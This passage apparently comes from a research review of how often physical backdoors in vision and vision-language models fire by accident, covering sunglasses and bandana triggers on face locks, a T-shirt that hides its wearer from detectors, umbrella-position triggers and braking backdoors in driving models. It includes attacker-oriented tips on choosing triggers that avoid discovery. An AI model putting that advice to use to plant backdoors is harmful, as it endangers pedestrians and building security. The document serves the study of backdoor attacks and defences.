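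The comparison is also confounded, because removing three people cut the number of names from ten to seven and the number of clean photographs by nearly a third. This probably had some effect of its own, since the average for the 26 other accessories more than doubled, and many of those, such as scarves and necklaces, have little in common with eyeglasses. A better control would have been to remove three volunteers with bare faces, or to photograph the same three without their glasses. Still, a smaller training set alone seems unlikely to take 14 pairs of sunglasses from zero to 100%.

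The result may also explain why Chen and colleagues found no lookalike glasses that set off their backdoor. Some of the 1,283 people in their training videos almost certainly wore glasses. Most large collections of faces already contain such counterexamples, so an attacker who uses eyewear as a trigger doesn't have to add them.

### Adding other bandanas on purpose

An attacker can also train the model on counterexamples, which Wenger and colleagues call false positive training. They tested this on the bandana backdoor, which was more prone to false positives. They photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas of randomly chosen styles and colors, labeled each photograph with the wearer's real name, and added the photographs to the training set. Then they retrained the model for every target label and tested it on the same 26 accessories.

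The false positive rates fell substantially but did not all reach zero. The supplement again shows the new rates only in a bar chart, next to the old ones.

The counterexamples were all bandanas, but the test accessories included headbands, hats and masks, so the models learned more than to ignore five particular bandanas. Because the counterexamples shared the trigger's general shape and position, those features were no longer enough to activate the backdoor, and headbands had less effect as well. An attacker therefore doesn't have to foresee every accessory. Later experiments with household robots applied the same principle using matched scenes.

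Wenger and colleagues do not report how the backdoor responded, before or after retraining, to the hardest lookalikes, which are bandanas other than the trigger and the five counterexamples. A visitor wearing a different bandana is the most obvious way to activate this backdoor by accident, and how often that would happen is unknown.

They also report no attack success rate or clean accuracy for the retrained models, so any loss in performance that came with the improvement is unknown too. The loss could be considerable because other bandanas closely resemble the trigger. When the model learns to give less weight to evidence in those bandanas, it also gives less weight to the same evidence in the attacker's own bandana when the light is poor or the cloth has slipped.

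The sunglasses results suggest that adding counterexamples may not weaken a backdoor much. The models trained with the three eyeglass wearers, who were unplanned counterexamples, still had an attack success rate of 94 to 100%. But clear eyeglasses differ from dark sunglasses more than one bandana differs from another. Until somebody measures attack success after retraining with close lookalikes, a drop in false positives could partly reflect a backdoor that has become weaker overall.

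False positive training also takes more work, because the attacker has to obtain photographs of the right people in several extra accessories and slip those into the training data. These photographs are correctly labeled, so a reviewer who checks names against faces would find nothing wrong, but might notice that an unusual number of the staff are wearing bandanas.

### A larger study with sunglasses and a fake beard

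The closest work to a replication is by Dao, Le and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), who modeled their data collection on the earlier study. They took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with seven triggers and set aside 8,104 of them to measure accidental activations.

In the earlier study, a poisoned photograph of one person is labeled with another person's name, which a careful reviewer could notice. Dao and colleagues instead keep every label correct and slightly change the pixels in photographs of the target person, so that the model comes to associate the trigger with that person. Their attack is also meant to work for only one wearer, so an accident can happen when somebody else wears the real trigger or when the object worn is a lookalike.

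| Accidental activation | Fake beard as trigger | Sunglasses as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike object | 50.8% | 0.7% |
| Real trigger on another person | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Real trigger on another person, after extra training against it | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The first row roughly matches the earlier results, in that many other things can imitate one trigger but almost nothing can imitate the sunglasses. Dao and colleagues used their own judgment to pick three lookalikes for each trigger, and three different choices could have given quite different rates.

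The extra training in the last row adds a term to the attack's objective that discourages the model from giving the target label to other people wearing the real trigger. It cut those accidents by about 70 to 80% without lowering the attack success rate, but the rates for lookalikes barely changed. Counterexamples normally cannot fix accidents caused by the exact trigger, but this term helps because it makes the wearer's face part of the trigger. The attacker can therefore no longer rely on lending the sunglasses to an accomplice.

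Penalizing responses to the wrong people did little to reduce responses to the wrong objects. In the earlier study, by contrast, counterexamples with five bandanas also reduced the response to hats and headbands. How far a counterexample's effect spreads seems to depend on what it has in common with the accidental activation it is meant to prevent, but neither study tested this systematically.

Eyeglasses in the training photographs protect the attacker from accidental activations when other people wear them, but Dao and colleagues found that they can cause such activations when the target person does. In a model trained without poisoned photographs, other people in sunglasses received the target label 26% of the time because the model had learned to associate eyewear with the target person. An attacker who wants to pass as the director at the office door therefore has reason to check whether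 the director wears glasses. If so, some of the wrong entries would have happened even without an attack.

### From ten volunteers to a real door

Both studies used only ten volunteers, which limited the range of hairstyles and face shapes, and those in the later study were all Asian and aged 20 to 25. The models that Wenger and colleagues trained chose among ten people, or seven without the eyeglass wearers. A real face-recognition lock chooses among hundreds of names and also has to handle strangers. Strangers might trigger a backdoor more easily, because the model has not learned a correct name for them that would compete with the accessory's effect.

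A larger training set probably reduces accidental activation, because it contains more hats, glasses and scarves on correctly labeled people. Wenger and colleagues planted the bandana and sunglasses backdoors in models trained to recognize up to 500 public figures, and the attack success rate stayed above 95%. They did not repeat the accessory test on those models. If the larger training set did reduce accidental activation, it did so with little loss in attack success.

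All three network designs also date from 2017 or earlier, and the researchers retrained only the last two layers. The frozen layers had learned to recognize people whatever they were wearing, so they may represent all headwear similarly, which would make it hard for the last two layers to distinguish a bandana from a headband. A network with every layer trained on the poisoned photographs might distinguish similar accessories better, but it might also learn other accidental cues. The accessory study provides no evidence for either possibility.

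The study also covers only two of the seven triggers. Nobody tested, for example, whether a bandage sets off the white-tape backdoor or whether freckles set off the one with colored dots. Wenger and colleagues caution in the earlier version of their paper that results for faces might not apply to other tasks. They ran a small object recognition test with a smiling yellow sticker as the trigger, but did not try any other stickers.

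### Whether a trigger can be both unique and common

Based on these results, Wenger and colleagues advise that a trigger be unique yet common, since they think false positives could make the model's owner suspicious. In the earlier version of the paper, they were more pessimistic about the attacker's prospects. They suggested using a custom 3D-printed object to make the trigger unique, but noted that any such object is conspicuous and that even a careful choice cannot guarantee a trigger free of false positives.

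A custom object is also harder to share with accomplices than a pair of shop-bought sunglasses, because someone has to make and deliver each copy.

However, a common object is easier for a defender to guess. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for working out which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, sets off a compromised model. The true trigger was among the method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. This kind of search depends on having something like the trigger among its candidates, and sunglasses and hats are obvious choices.

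The advice has some merit, but it treats uniqueness as a property of the object, which the sunglasses experiment contradicts. The same pair had almost no effective lookalikes in one training set and at least 15 in another. Similar objects on correctly labeled people kept most lookalikes from activating the backdoor, and a training set is more likely to include such objects if they are common. A rare kind of object has fewer lookalikes in the world but also fewer naturally occurring counterexamples in the training data, so the model may respond to anything that vaguely resembles it.

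This suggests that the attacker should choose an unusual item from a common category, such as a rare design of sunglasses. Few visitors would own that design, the model would learn to distinguish it from other people's eyewear during training, and wearing it would not attract attention at the entrance. The two studies of photographs are consistent with this, but neither compared a rare pair of sunglasses with a popular one. The advantage would also be smaller if staff took off their glasses for their enrollment photographs.

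## Filmed tests with near-miss clothing and object positions

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front, bought online for about $3.50, to hide its wearer from object detectors. The shirt is an unusual design in a very common category, which is roughly what the accessory studies suggest an attacker should look for. An object detector draws a labeled box around each person or thing it finds in a picture, but when this backdoor fires, it draws no box around the wearer. An accidental activation therefore means that the detector misses somebody, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

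### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

To plant the backdoor, Ma and colleagues filmed volunteers and drew boxes around everyone except the person in the trigger shirt. A detector trained on these pictures learns to treat the wearer as background. The researchers added 552 of the pictures to about 14,000 ordinary photographs from VOC, a standard collection with 20 object categories. As counterexamples for color, they also drew boxes around volunteers who wore the same bear shirt in black or yellow.

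The researchers shot 19 uncut test videos on a phone, about 11,800 frames in total. The settings include a meeting room, a car park entrance, a basketball court and a crowded cafeteria. None of the people who wore the trigger had appeared in the training pictures.

Three of the four detectors, YOLO-V3, YOLO-V4 and CenterNet, find and label objects in a single pass. They missed the wearer in 83 to 100% of frames, depending on the video, and in about two thirds of cases they missed the wearer in every frame. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. The attack's average success rate on this detector was only 14% when the attacker just poisoned pictures, but 94% when the attacker also controlled the training process.

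The single-pass detectors' scores for finding people changed by less than one point on VOC's test photographs, so ordinary clothes can't have set off the backdoor very often. However, few people in those photographs are likely to have worn anything like the bear shirt.

### Other colors, other patterns and the back of the shirt

The trigger has two parts, the blue cloth and the bear, and Ma and colleagues filmed people with only one of them in view.

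| In view | How often the detector missed the wearer |
|---|---|
| Blue shirt with the bear | 83–100% of frames in each video |
| Same bear on black or yellow, colors used in training | Detected; no rate given |
| Same bear on red or grey, colors not used in training | Detected; no rate given |
| Blue shirt from behind, bear hidden | 0.75% (5 of 661 frames) |
| Three other blue shirts with different patterns | 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% |

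*Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), an earlier version of the study, gave no rates for other blue shirts. These rates are the most informative part of the newer version, because the 14.5% figure shows that a different shirt can sometimes hide its wearer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures, which included the bear on other colors but no other patterns on blue. They expect that adding such patterns would fix the problem, but did not test this.

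That explanation fits the principle of counterexamples, but it omits the thousands of correctly boxed people in VOC, some of whom must be wearing blue. The detectors probably learned from them that blue cloth alone is not enough, much as the eyeglass wearers protected the sunglasses backdoor. This would explain why two of the three other blue shirts had almost no effect, but not why the third had a larger one.

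Ma and colleagues report no rates for a clean detector on the same clips, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors caused by blur or bad light. The five missed frames from behind could easily be such errors. The 14.5% rate is harder to explain as ordinary error because the rates for the other two clips are near zero.

The colors are also a weaker test than they seem, because black, yellow, red and grey are all far from the trigger's blue. Nobody filmed the bear on navy or turquoise, or a blue shirt with a different bear or the same bear at half the size. A passer-by who happened to wear one of these would resemble the trigger much more closely than anyone filmed in the near-miss clothing.

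A stranger wearing the same shirt would almost certainly go undetected, since the backdoor worked on all five students who took turns wearing it. Ma and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which the trigger is a company's uniform and a self-driving car fails to detect the employees. The videos don't show how many strangers would own the bear shirt.

Adding the last 50 poisoned pictures, taken in poor light or from far away, raised the attack's average success rate on YOLO-V3 from 86% to 98%. These pictures may also have made the backdoor less specific to its intended trigger, but this is unconfirmed because the study has no before-and-after comparison for the other blue shirts.

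### A person under an umbrella

The trigger in *CIS-BA* is the position of an umbrella held over a person's head, and in principle any person and any umbrella will work. In one version of the attack, the detector labels the person a stop sign, and in another it fails to detect the person.

The condition compares the box around the person with the box around the umbrella. The top of the person's head must be below the top of the umbrella's box but above its bottom, and the person's left and right edges must both lie within the umbrella's width. Someone standing squarely under an open umbrella meets the condition, but someone who holds it out to one side, or whose elbow sticks out beyond the rim, does not.

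The attacker can use existing pictures. Of the 118,287 training photographs in COCO, another standard collection, 1,779 showed a person under an umbrella, and the researchers changed only the labels. People near an umbrella but not under it kept their correct labels and served as counterexamples.

To measure false triggers, the researchers filmed three videos in which a person moved an umbrella in and out of position. They counted how often the backdoor fired on the 3,199 frames that did not meet the trigger condition.

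| Detector and error | Video 7 (1,292 frames) | Video 8 (1,090 frames) | Video 9 (817 frames) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V3, stop sign | 1.00% | 0.92% | 1.47% | 1.13% |
| YOLO-V3, missed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.40% | 0.47% |
| YOLO-V8, stop sign | 0.78% | 0.00% | 10.99% | 3.92% |
| YOLO-V8, missed | 0.31% | 0.09% | 4.47% | 1.62% |

*CIS-BA* gives the range as 0.47% to 3.92%, but these are averages over three videos. The highest average comes mostly from video 9, which accounts for about 90 of the roughly 100 false stop signs with YOLO-V8.

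A clean detector would hardly ever label a person as a stop sign, so that error is stronger evidence of a false trigger than a missed person is. Ordinary errors could account for part of the rate in the rows for missed people, but those rates are mostly lower, so ordinary errors can't have added much.

These rates exclude by far the most common accident, a pedestrian walking under an umbrella in the rain, which meets the attacker's condition exactly. On such frames in the same three videos, the average success rate was 95 to 98%. On a wet day, such a detector would make many more mistakes about people under umbrellas than about people beside umbrellas.

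### Why the errors gather at the boundary

In video 9, the false triggers came from frames in which the person only just failed the condition, and the attack's failures came from frames in which the person only just met it. This video used a different umbrella from the other two. The paper recommends a larger umbrella to attackers who want fewer errors, presumably because it leaves more room on either side of the person, who then spends less time near the edge.

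Any trigger that depends on a continuous quantity has a zone like this. Under the attacker's rule, moving the umbrella by a centimeter can change the required answer from "person" to "stop sign". But that centimeter barely changes the picture, and small changes to a picture normally change a network's scores only a little, so the score for "stop sign" has to pass through intermediate values between a clear no and a clear yes. Training also doesn't fix exactly where this happens, because there are no labeled examples in the gap between the closest ones on either side of the boundary. More examples near the boundary would narrow the zone without removing it.

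A simple model shows how much the measured rate depends on the film. Let m be the distance in centimeters by which a frame meets the condition, with negative values for frames that fail it. Suppose the chance of firing follows an S-shaped curve,

chance of firing = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/w))

where w sets the width of the uncertain zone. Let f be the share of failing frames in each centimeter next to the boundary. Adding up the chances over all the failing frames gives

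false-trigger rate ≈ 0.69 × f × w

Suppose the width is 2 cm. If each centimeter near the boundary contains 1% of the failing frames, the false-trigger rate is about 1.4%. If the person stays near the boundary and that share rises to 8%, the same detector has a rate of 11%. The false-trigger rate for a continuous trigger therefore depends on the filming as much as on the model.

YOLO-V8 made far more errors than YOLO-V3 on the same frames of video 9, so the filming can't explain all of them. YOLO-V8 also missed more of the frames that do meet the condition, with a success rate of 92.5% for the stop-sign attack against 95.7% for YOLO-V3. A wider zone of uncertainty fits both differences better than a learned boundary that lies too far out, which should have led to fewer misses.

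Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, mapped such a zone for another continuous trigger, the angle of an object. They trained a traffic-sign classifier on signs turned by exactly 90 degrees, and the backdoor then activated on at least half of the signs at any angle from 75 to 110 degrees. This poses little risk on real roads, where few signs are turned that far.

Ordinary objects near the trigger boundary can cause many accidental activations. Wu and colleagues attacked a detector using bottles tilted by 15 degrees as the trigger. A clean detector found 85.7% of the unrotated bottles, but detection fell to 69.0% or lower with 1% of the training data poisoned and to under 60% with 5% poisoned. Triggers of 30 degrees or more lowered it by at most 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector has trouble separating ordinary objects from the 15-degree trigger because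 they already lean a little. An attacker can avoid most of these accidents by choosing an angle that ordinary objects seldom come near, but people routinely move umbrellas across the *CIS-BA* boundary.

*CIS-BA* probably overstates how much its false triggers differ from the behavior of backdoors that respond to a visual pattern. The visible portion of the bear, its size in the frame and the shade of blue also vary continuously, and *DETOUR* found that even a pasted patch loses its effect as it moves away from the position used in training.

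In one video from the T-shirt study, the camera circles from behind the wearer to the front. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of about 100% for this video, but also say that the detectors found the wearer while the bear was out of sight. Both can be true only if the success rate excludes the frames shot from behind. Someone must therefore have decided how much of the bear had to be visible for a frame to count, and one would expect errors in the frames near that cutoff.

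The two designs complement each other. Ma and colleagues changed one part of the trigger at a time, which showed that the detectors needed both the cloth and the bear. But most of their near-misses are far from the boundary, so their low rates are little evidence about close lookalikes. The umbrella videos cross the boundary repeatedly and so capture the errors there, but they cover only two people and two umbrellas, at one distance and in one kind of light.

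### Thousands of frames, a few dozen trials

Film captures unplanned variation better than posed photographs do, because people turn, cloth folds and the light changes. It also produces large samples with little effort. Both studies filmed at 60 frames per second, so the 11,800 frames of the T-shirt study last a little over three minutes, and the 3,199 frames of the umbrella test last 53 seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace moves about two centimeters between frames, so if the backdoor fires on one frame, it will probably fire on the next, and the second error adds very little information.

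A better unit might be each time the person moves the umbrella out of position. If each one lasts a second or two, 53 seconds contain roughly 25 to 50 of them.

Survey statisticians use a standard correction for samples that come in clusters:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here n is the number of frames, k the number per video, and r the correlation between frames from the same video. For YOLO-V8's false stop signs, the differences between the three videos imply an r of about 0.1, so the 3,199 frames provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. This is a rough estimate, since three videos are too few to measure r well. For YOLO-V3's false stop signs, the three videos agree so closely that the formula shows no clustering by video, although errors could still occur in runs of consecutive frames within each video.

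The same caution applies to the one worrying rate for clothing, 14.5%. Ma and colleagues don't give the lengths of the clips with the other blue shirts, but a rate of 0.42% matches one missed frame in about 240, or four seconds of film. If the clip with the 14.5% rate was equally long, the detector missed the wearer in 35 frames, a little over half a second in total. The cause could be one fold in the cloth that happened to look like a bear, but it could equally be a weakness that would show up with every copy of that shirt, and one short clip isn't enough to tell which.

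The danger also depends on whether the missed frames are scattered or consecutive. Many systems track people from frame to frame and can fill in a gap of one or two frames, so 35 scattered misses might do no harm. If all 35 came in a row, a car at 50 kilometers an hour would travel about eight meters without detecting the pedestrian. Neither study reports how many separate lapses there were or how long each lasted, although the existing videos contain this information.

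## Counts of trigger-like content in existing image collections

The number of accidental activations depends on how often a backdoor fires on the wrong blue shirt, which a filmed test can measure, and on how many such shirts pass the camera. The share of images containing such a shirt is the prevalence, p, in the activation formula. Image collections that researchers have already labeled give a first estimate of p, though estimates for the same object can differ widely. One driving study found cone-like shapes in only 129 images, while traffic cones appear in about a quarter of the images in another driving collection.

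### Objects that appear alongside everything else

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched two public collections for objects that could serve as triggers in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the published version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. ImageNet has 1.3 million training images with about three labeled objects each, and Open Images has 1.7 million with almost ten each. Some of these images already show two objects together, such as a pencil on a table. Relabeling all such images as "chair" turns the pencil into a trigger without anyone having to take new photographs.

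To search for triggers, the researchers first build a network in which each point is a kind of object. The line between two points is labeled with the number of images that contain both objects. They then rank the objects by centrality, a family of measures of how well connected a point is, because a useful trigger has to appear with many other objects and often with each of them. Jeans, for example, appear with scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles in 81 to 268 Open Images pictures each.

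Next they choose classes to poison whose objects appear in many images with the trigger but in few with one another. Otherwise, the model could associate the target label with another object that often appears in the poisoned images, such as a guitar. Finally, they give the target label to images that show both a chosen object and the trigger, and keep the original labels on images of the object without the trigger.

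The researchers required at least five classes per trigger, each with 200 clean images and 50 images containing the trigger. Their appendix names 25 triggers for ImageNet, including jeans, doormats, plastic bags and wigs, and nine for Open Images: wheels, chairs, glasses, jeans, dresses, suits, sunglasses, tires and houseplants. The ImageNet list is incomplete because it omits the chain-link fence they used in their main experiments.

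They also removed triggers such as "man" and "human hand", because these could get into a picture by accident and activate the backdoor. This filter is sensible, but it seems odd not to extend it to jeans and chairs, which also get into pictures by accident. The search ranks objects highly for appearing in many scenes, so it favors triggers with a high p. That suits researchers who need training data, but not an attacker who wants few accidental activations.

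A pair of objects would make a rarer trigger than a single object. The researchers found that 88% of possible pairs among 25 Open Images triggers shared more than 30 poisonable classes. They counted these overlaps but did not train a model to respond to a pair.

### Clean accuracy without the trigger

| Collection | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
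| Open Images | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 70% | 58% |

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose clean (correctly labeled) training images without the trigger, so c in the m/(m + c) formula was zero or close to it. They also measured clean accuracy only on images without the trigger, so accidental activation by the trigger object itself could not lower that score, even for an object as common as jeans.

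Something else must explain the loss of 7 to 11 points. The poisoned pictures are real photographs that contain much more than the trigger. Nearly every picture of jeans probably shows a person's legs, so the model may have learned to give the target label to people in general. Clean accuracy fell to 58% on Open Images and 59% on ImageNet without the step that keeps the poisoned classes apart, which supports this kind of explanation. But clean accuracy also rose with the share of poisoned images, which is hard to reconcile with stray activations as the main cause. A count of how many errors went to the target label would help settle this, but the researchers don't give one.

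Labeling errors also make these counts less reliable. ImageNet normally has one label per image, so the researchers used another model to label the other objects. When they checked 20 images by hand, they found that the model had missed 16 objects and added 14 that were not there. Some of the "clean" ImageNet pictures must therefore contain the trigger.

### Cones and mud on the road

Liao, Cao and colleagues (*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, 2025) compared their triggers with ordinary road scenes before using them. They attacked lane-detection models, using an image-editing model to add a patch of mud or a small traffic cone to road photographs. When the backdoor is activated, the lane-detection model outputs shifted or rotated lanes, or fails to detect them.

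The comparison uses LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network responds to two images. Identical images score 0, and images that look less alike score higher. The researchers keep one set of innocent patterns that resemble a trigger and another of the triggers they have already made. They accept a new trigger only if it scores above 0.15 against the innocent patterns and below 0.15 against the existing triggers.

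Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 clean images and no mud-like textures. They don't say which collection they counted. They trained on CULane, which has about 88,000 training images, and TuSimple, which has about 3,600, so 129 images could be 0.15% or 3.6% of the total.

They also report a false-positive rate "as low as 8.2%" on benign driving data such as TuSimple, but don't say exactly what it counts. The lane-shifting attack moves every point by 60 pixels, and the accuracy measure accepts a point only if it is within 20 pixels of the right place. If the backdoor fired on 8.2% of ordinary road images, clean accuracy should therefore fall by about eight points. With the mud trigger, the four models lost only 0.1 to 1.5 points on TuSimple. The 8.2% is more likely to be the share of innocent patterns that score below 0.15 against a trigger, which would make it the filter's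 error rate rather than the model's.

Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that the model can tell a trigger from a harmless object. In tests on closed roads, the researchers set out real cones of two shapes and colors, and the attack succeeded in 57 of 100 photographs, even though the model had learned from computer-generated cones. A model that responds to an attacker's unfamiliar cones may also respond to a road crew's. Liao and colleagues concede that false positives are inevitable once people use a model in the open world.

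The mud results show that clean accuracy can fall even when the trigger's prevalence is zero. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the four models lost 0.8 to 3.1 points on CULane. One of them, LaneATT, scored 75.0% without a backdoor, 75.3% with 1% of the data poisoned and 73.2% with 15%. This loss depends on how much poison the attacker uses, so counting mud in ordinary photographs would not predict it.

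### Thirty green cars

Color and texture triggers are harder to count because few collections have labels for them, so someone has to look through the pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this for cars in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, all tiny, in ten classes. They found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls, and relabeled them as birds.

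The attack targeted a model that 100 participants trained jointly. In each round, a server sent the current model to ten participants, who trained it on their own pictures, and then averaged their changes. The researchers gave the attacker all the training images with the trigger, so the honest participants had none that could counteract the backdoor.

The honest participants' data still weakened the backdoor. The attack success rate was almost 100% after a single round with the attacker, then declined unevenly as training continued. The green-car backdoor did worse than the striped-wall one, although the attacker trained on 27 green cars and only nine striped walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the honest participants' own images, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor. They did not test this directly, but it fits the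 idea that similar images in ordinary data act as counterexamples. They add that the attack still works when honest participants hold similar images, but the backdoor fades faster.

The same paper calls false positives "not well-defined" for this backdoor, because the model also labels real birds as birds. That seems too pessimistic, because one could count the non-bird pictures that the model labels as birds and subtract the number that a clean model mislabels the same way.

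Ordinary test scores would not reveal accidental activations either. According to *PRECAD* (2021), a study of defenses for jointly trained models, the CIFAR-10 test set contains only four cars in front of striped walls. Misclassifying all four would lower clean accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) removes the striped-wall cars from both the honest participants' data and the test set, which makes the trigger unique but also makes exact-trigger accidents impossible to observe.

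### How little rare features cost

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) state in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* that a backdoor often has a minimal effect on accuracy if its trigger is a rare feature. They planted 14 such backdoors in models for six image collections and trained seven clean models for comparison. For each backdoor, they relabeled every training image that had the chosen feature, so no correctly labeled examples of it remained.

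Their results mostly support the rule, with accuracy ranging from four points below the matching clean model to one point above it. But rarity alone does not explain the size of the losses. A smaller network scored 88% on CIFAR-10 without a backdoor and 85% with green cars as the trigger, a difference of about 300 test images. The test set seems to contain only seven green cars, since Sun and colleagues' success rates for this trigger change in steps of one seventh. Nearly all the extra errors must therefore involve other images. Some may be greenish cars that the model misclassifies as frogs, the target label, and others may reflect random variation between training runs.

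The rates for the striped walls change in steps of one sixth, which suggests six test images, but *PRECAD* reports four. Even in a fixed collection, people may disagree about what counts as a striped wall.

A trigger's description can also make it sound more common than it is. One backdoor responds to the sign-language letter A "in good lighting condition", which seems to describe most photographs of the letter. Yet the model's accuracy on the clean test set rounds to 100%. The collection has 29 classes of about equal size, so accuracy would round to a lower figure if the backdoor fired on more than about a seventh of the A's. Either the researchers meant an unusual kind of lighting or they kept images with the trigger out of the clean test.

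Attackers also find few photographs that contain a rare feature, but they can make as many poisoned examples as they need by editing the trigger into photographs, as in *Beyond Corner Patches*. Editing does not change how often people happen to be wearing sunglasses in the images given to the finished model.

### Eyeglasses and traffic cones in the activation formula

CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, has a label for eyeglasses. *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) reports 14 photographs without eyeglasses for every one with them, which puts eyeglasses in 6.7% of the total. An audit, *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), found errors in 3% of the positive eyeglasses labels and 0.43% of the negative ones. Correcting for both raises the share to about 6.9%. Other labels are much less accurate. The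 audit found that 57% of the photographs labeled as showing a goatee were mislabeled, so that count is unreliable for estimating lookalikes for a fake-beard trigger.

Suppose the trigger at the office door were any pair of eyeglasses, and that the backdoor fired on 95% of wearers. With 300 visitors a day,

A = 300 × 0.069 × 0.95 ≈ 20

The lock would identify about 20 people a day as the director. If the trigger is one particular pair of sunglasses, the 6.9% is closer to the prevalence of lookalikes, and the number of errors depends on the training set. The accessory study found that other sunglasses almost never triggered the backdoor in one set of models and always triggered it in another. If those rates held for all eyewear, the lock would make between zero and 21 such errors a day.

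Eyeglasses would also be hard to plant as a trigger by adding pictures. CelebA has roughly 14,000 correctly labeled photographs with eyeglasses. By the m/(m + c) formula, an attacker would need to add about 69,000 poisoned ones, a quarter of the enlarged collection, to reach a probability of 0.83. An attacker who can relabel existing photographs, as Sun and colleagues did, avoids this problem because relabeling turns correctly labeled photographs (c) into poisoned ones (m).

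Traffic cones appear in about 24% of the annotated images in nuImages, a driving collection. Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogs image collections, counts 22,194 images with cones, and *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) puts the number of annotated images at 93,000. The easiest figure to find is for the companion collection nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, where *data card nuScenes* lists 97,959 boxes around cones, or 8.4% of all boxes. This percentage is a poor guide to the share of images with cones, because cones often stand in rows and one image can contain many boxes.

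The last column of this table applies the formula to each count, assuming the backdoor fires on 95% of images with the feature.

| Feature | Collection | Share of images | Accidents per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud-like texture | Clean lane images | 0% | 0 |
| Car in front of a striped wall | CIFAR-10 | 0.02% | 23 |
| Car with a racing stripe | CIFAR-10 | 0.04% | 40 |
| Green car | CIFAR-10 | 0.06% | 57 |
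| Cone-like shape | Clean lane images | 0.15% or 3.6% | 139 or 3,400 |
| Eyeglasses | CelebA | 6.9% | 6,600 |
| Traffic cone | nuImages | 24% | 22,700 |

The CIFAR-10 rows assume that all the counted cars are in the training set. Because only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show cars, the three shares and the accidents would be ten times as high for a camera that photographs only cars.

The figure for nuImages is almost certainly too high for a real cone backdoor, because many of the cones must be small and far away. When Liao and colleagues shrank their mud trigger from 40 pixels across to 10, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 32%. A fair estimate would count only cones large enough to set off the backdoor, or use a lower activation rate for smaller ones.

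### A particular street, shop or season

The two estimates for cones may both be accurate for their own collections. A nuImages picture can come from any of six cameras around the car, and its annotators were asked to mark every cone, whereas a lane detector uses only images of the road ahead. The pictures were also taken in different places.

Neither collection is a random sample of streets. *nuScenes* (2019) covers drives through a few districts of Boston and Singapore known for dense traffic, and its 1,000 scenes were chosen by hand as "interesting", including potentially dangerous ones. Roadworks were probably more likely to be chosen than an empty street. CelebA has a similar problem, since celebrities may take off their glasses for photographs more often than office workers do at a door camera.

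Like the filmed tests, these collections contain fewer independent observations than their size suggests. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and supplies two sets of images per second, so one row of cones can appear in dozens of images. According to *MOON* (2016), a study of facial attributes, CelebA has about 20 photographs each of some 10,000 people, so a celebrity who always wears glasses is counted about 20 times.

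Even an accurate yearly average can be far from the rate on a particular day. Suppose 2% of an office's visitors wear the trigger sunglasses over a year, but the share is 6% in the three summer months and 0.7% in the other nine. With 300 visitors a day and a 95% activation rate, the lock makes about 17 errors a day in summer and two a day in winter. An attacker who tested the backdoor in January would badly underestimate the risk of discovery in July. The yearly average for the city would be useless at an optician's, where customers try on sunglasses in front of a mirror. Likewise, a street with roadworks may have cones in almost every image for two months and then none.

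If the staff's enrollment photographs were taken in winter, the training set may contain few sunglasses as counterexamples. The backdoor could then respond to a wider range of sunglasses when more people start wearing them.

Footage from the camera itself would give a better estimate of how often a trigger appears, but the camera's owner has the footage without knowing which object to count. The attacker knows the object but may have to stand outside and watch. If none of 300 visitors in a day wears the trigger, its prevalence could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. A second day of watching adds little if most of the visitors are the same employees wearing the same glasses.

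## Trigger-free tests on driving models and household robots

Most camera images contain neither the trigger nor a lookalike, so a backdoor that fires on a very small fraction of them can still activate by accident many times. To measure this, researchers run a backdoored model on images meant to lack the trigger and count how often the attacker's output appears anyway. Most of the recent tests use vision-language models, which take an image and a question, then answer in text. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer word by word. A car could query such a model for the safest next action and pass the answer to an ordinary control program.

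These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses an instruction, such as "brake suddenly", instead of a target label. The backdoor has fired if the model's answer gives that instruction.

### Braking for a football

Ni and colleagues' BadVLMDriver attack planted backdoors in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using five trigger objects: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. They took 3,000 front-camera photographs from nuScenes and used an image-editing model to add the trigger object to each one. They then trained each model to output advice to brake or accelerate suddenly for the edited photographs, and its usual advice for the originals.

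The test used another 1,000 nuScenes photographs. With the object edited in, the models gave the attacker's advice 57 to 90% of the time. The false attack rate is the share of the unedited photographs on which they gave the attacker's advice.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
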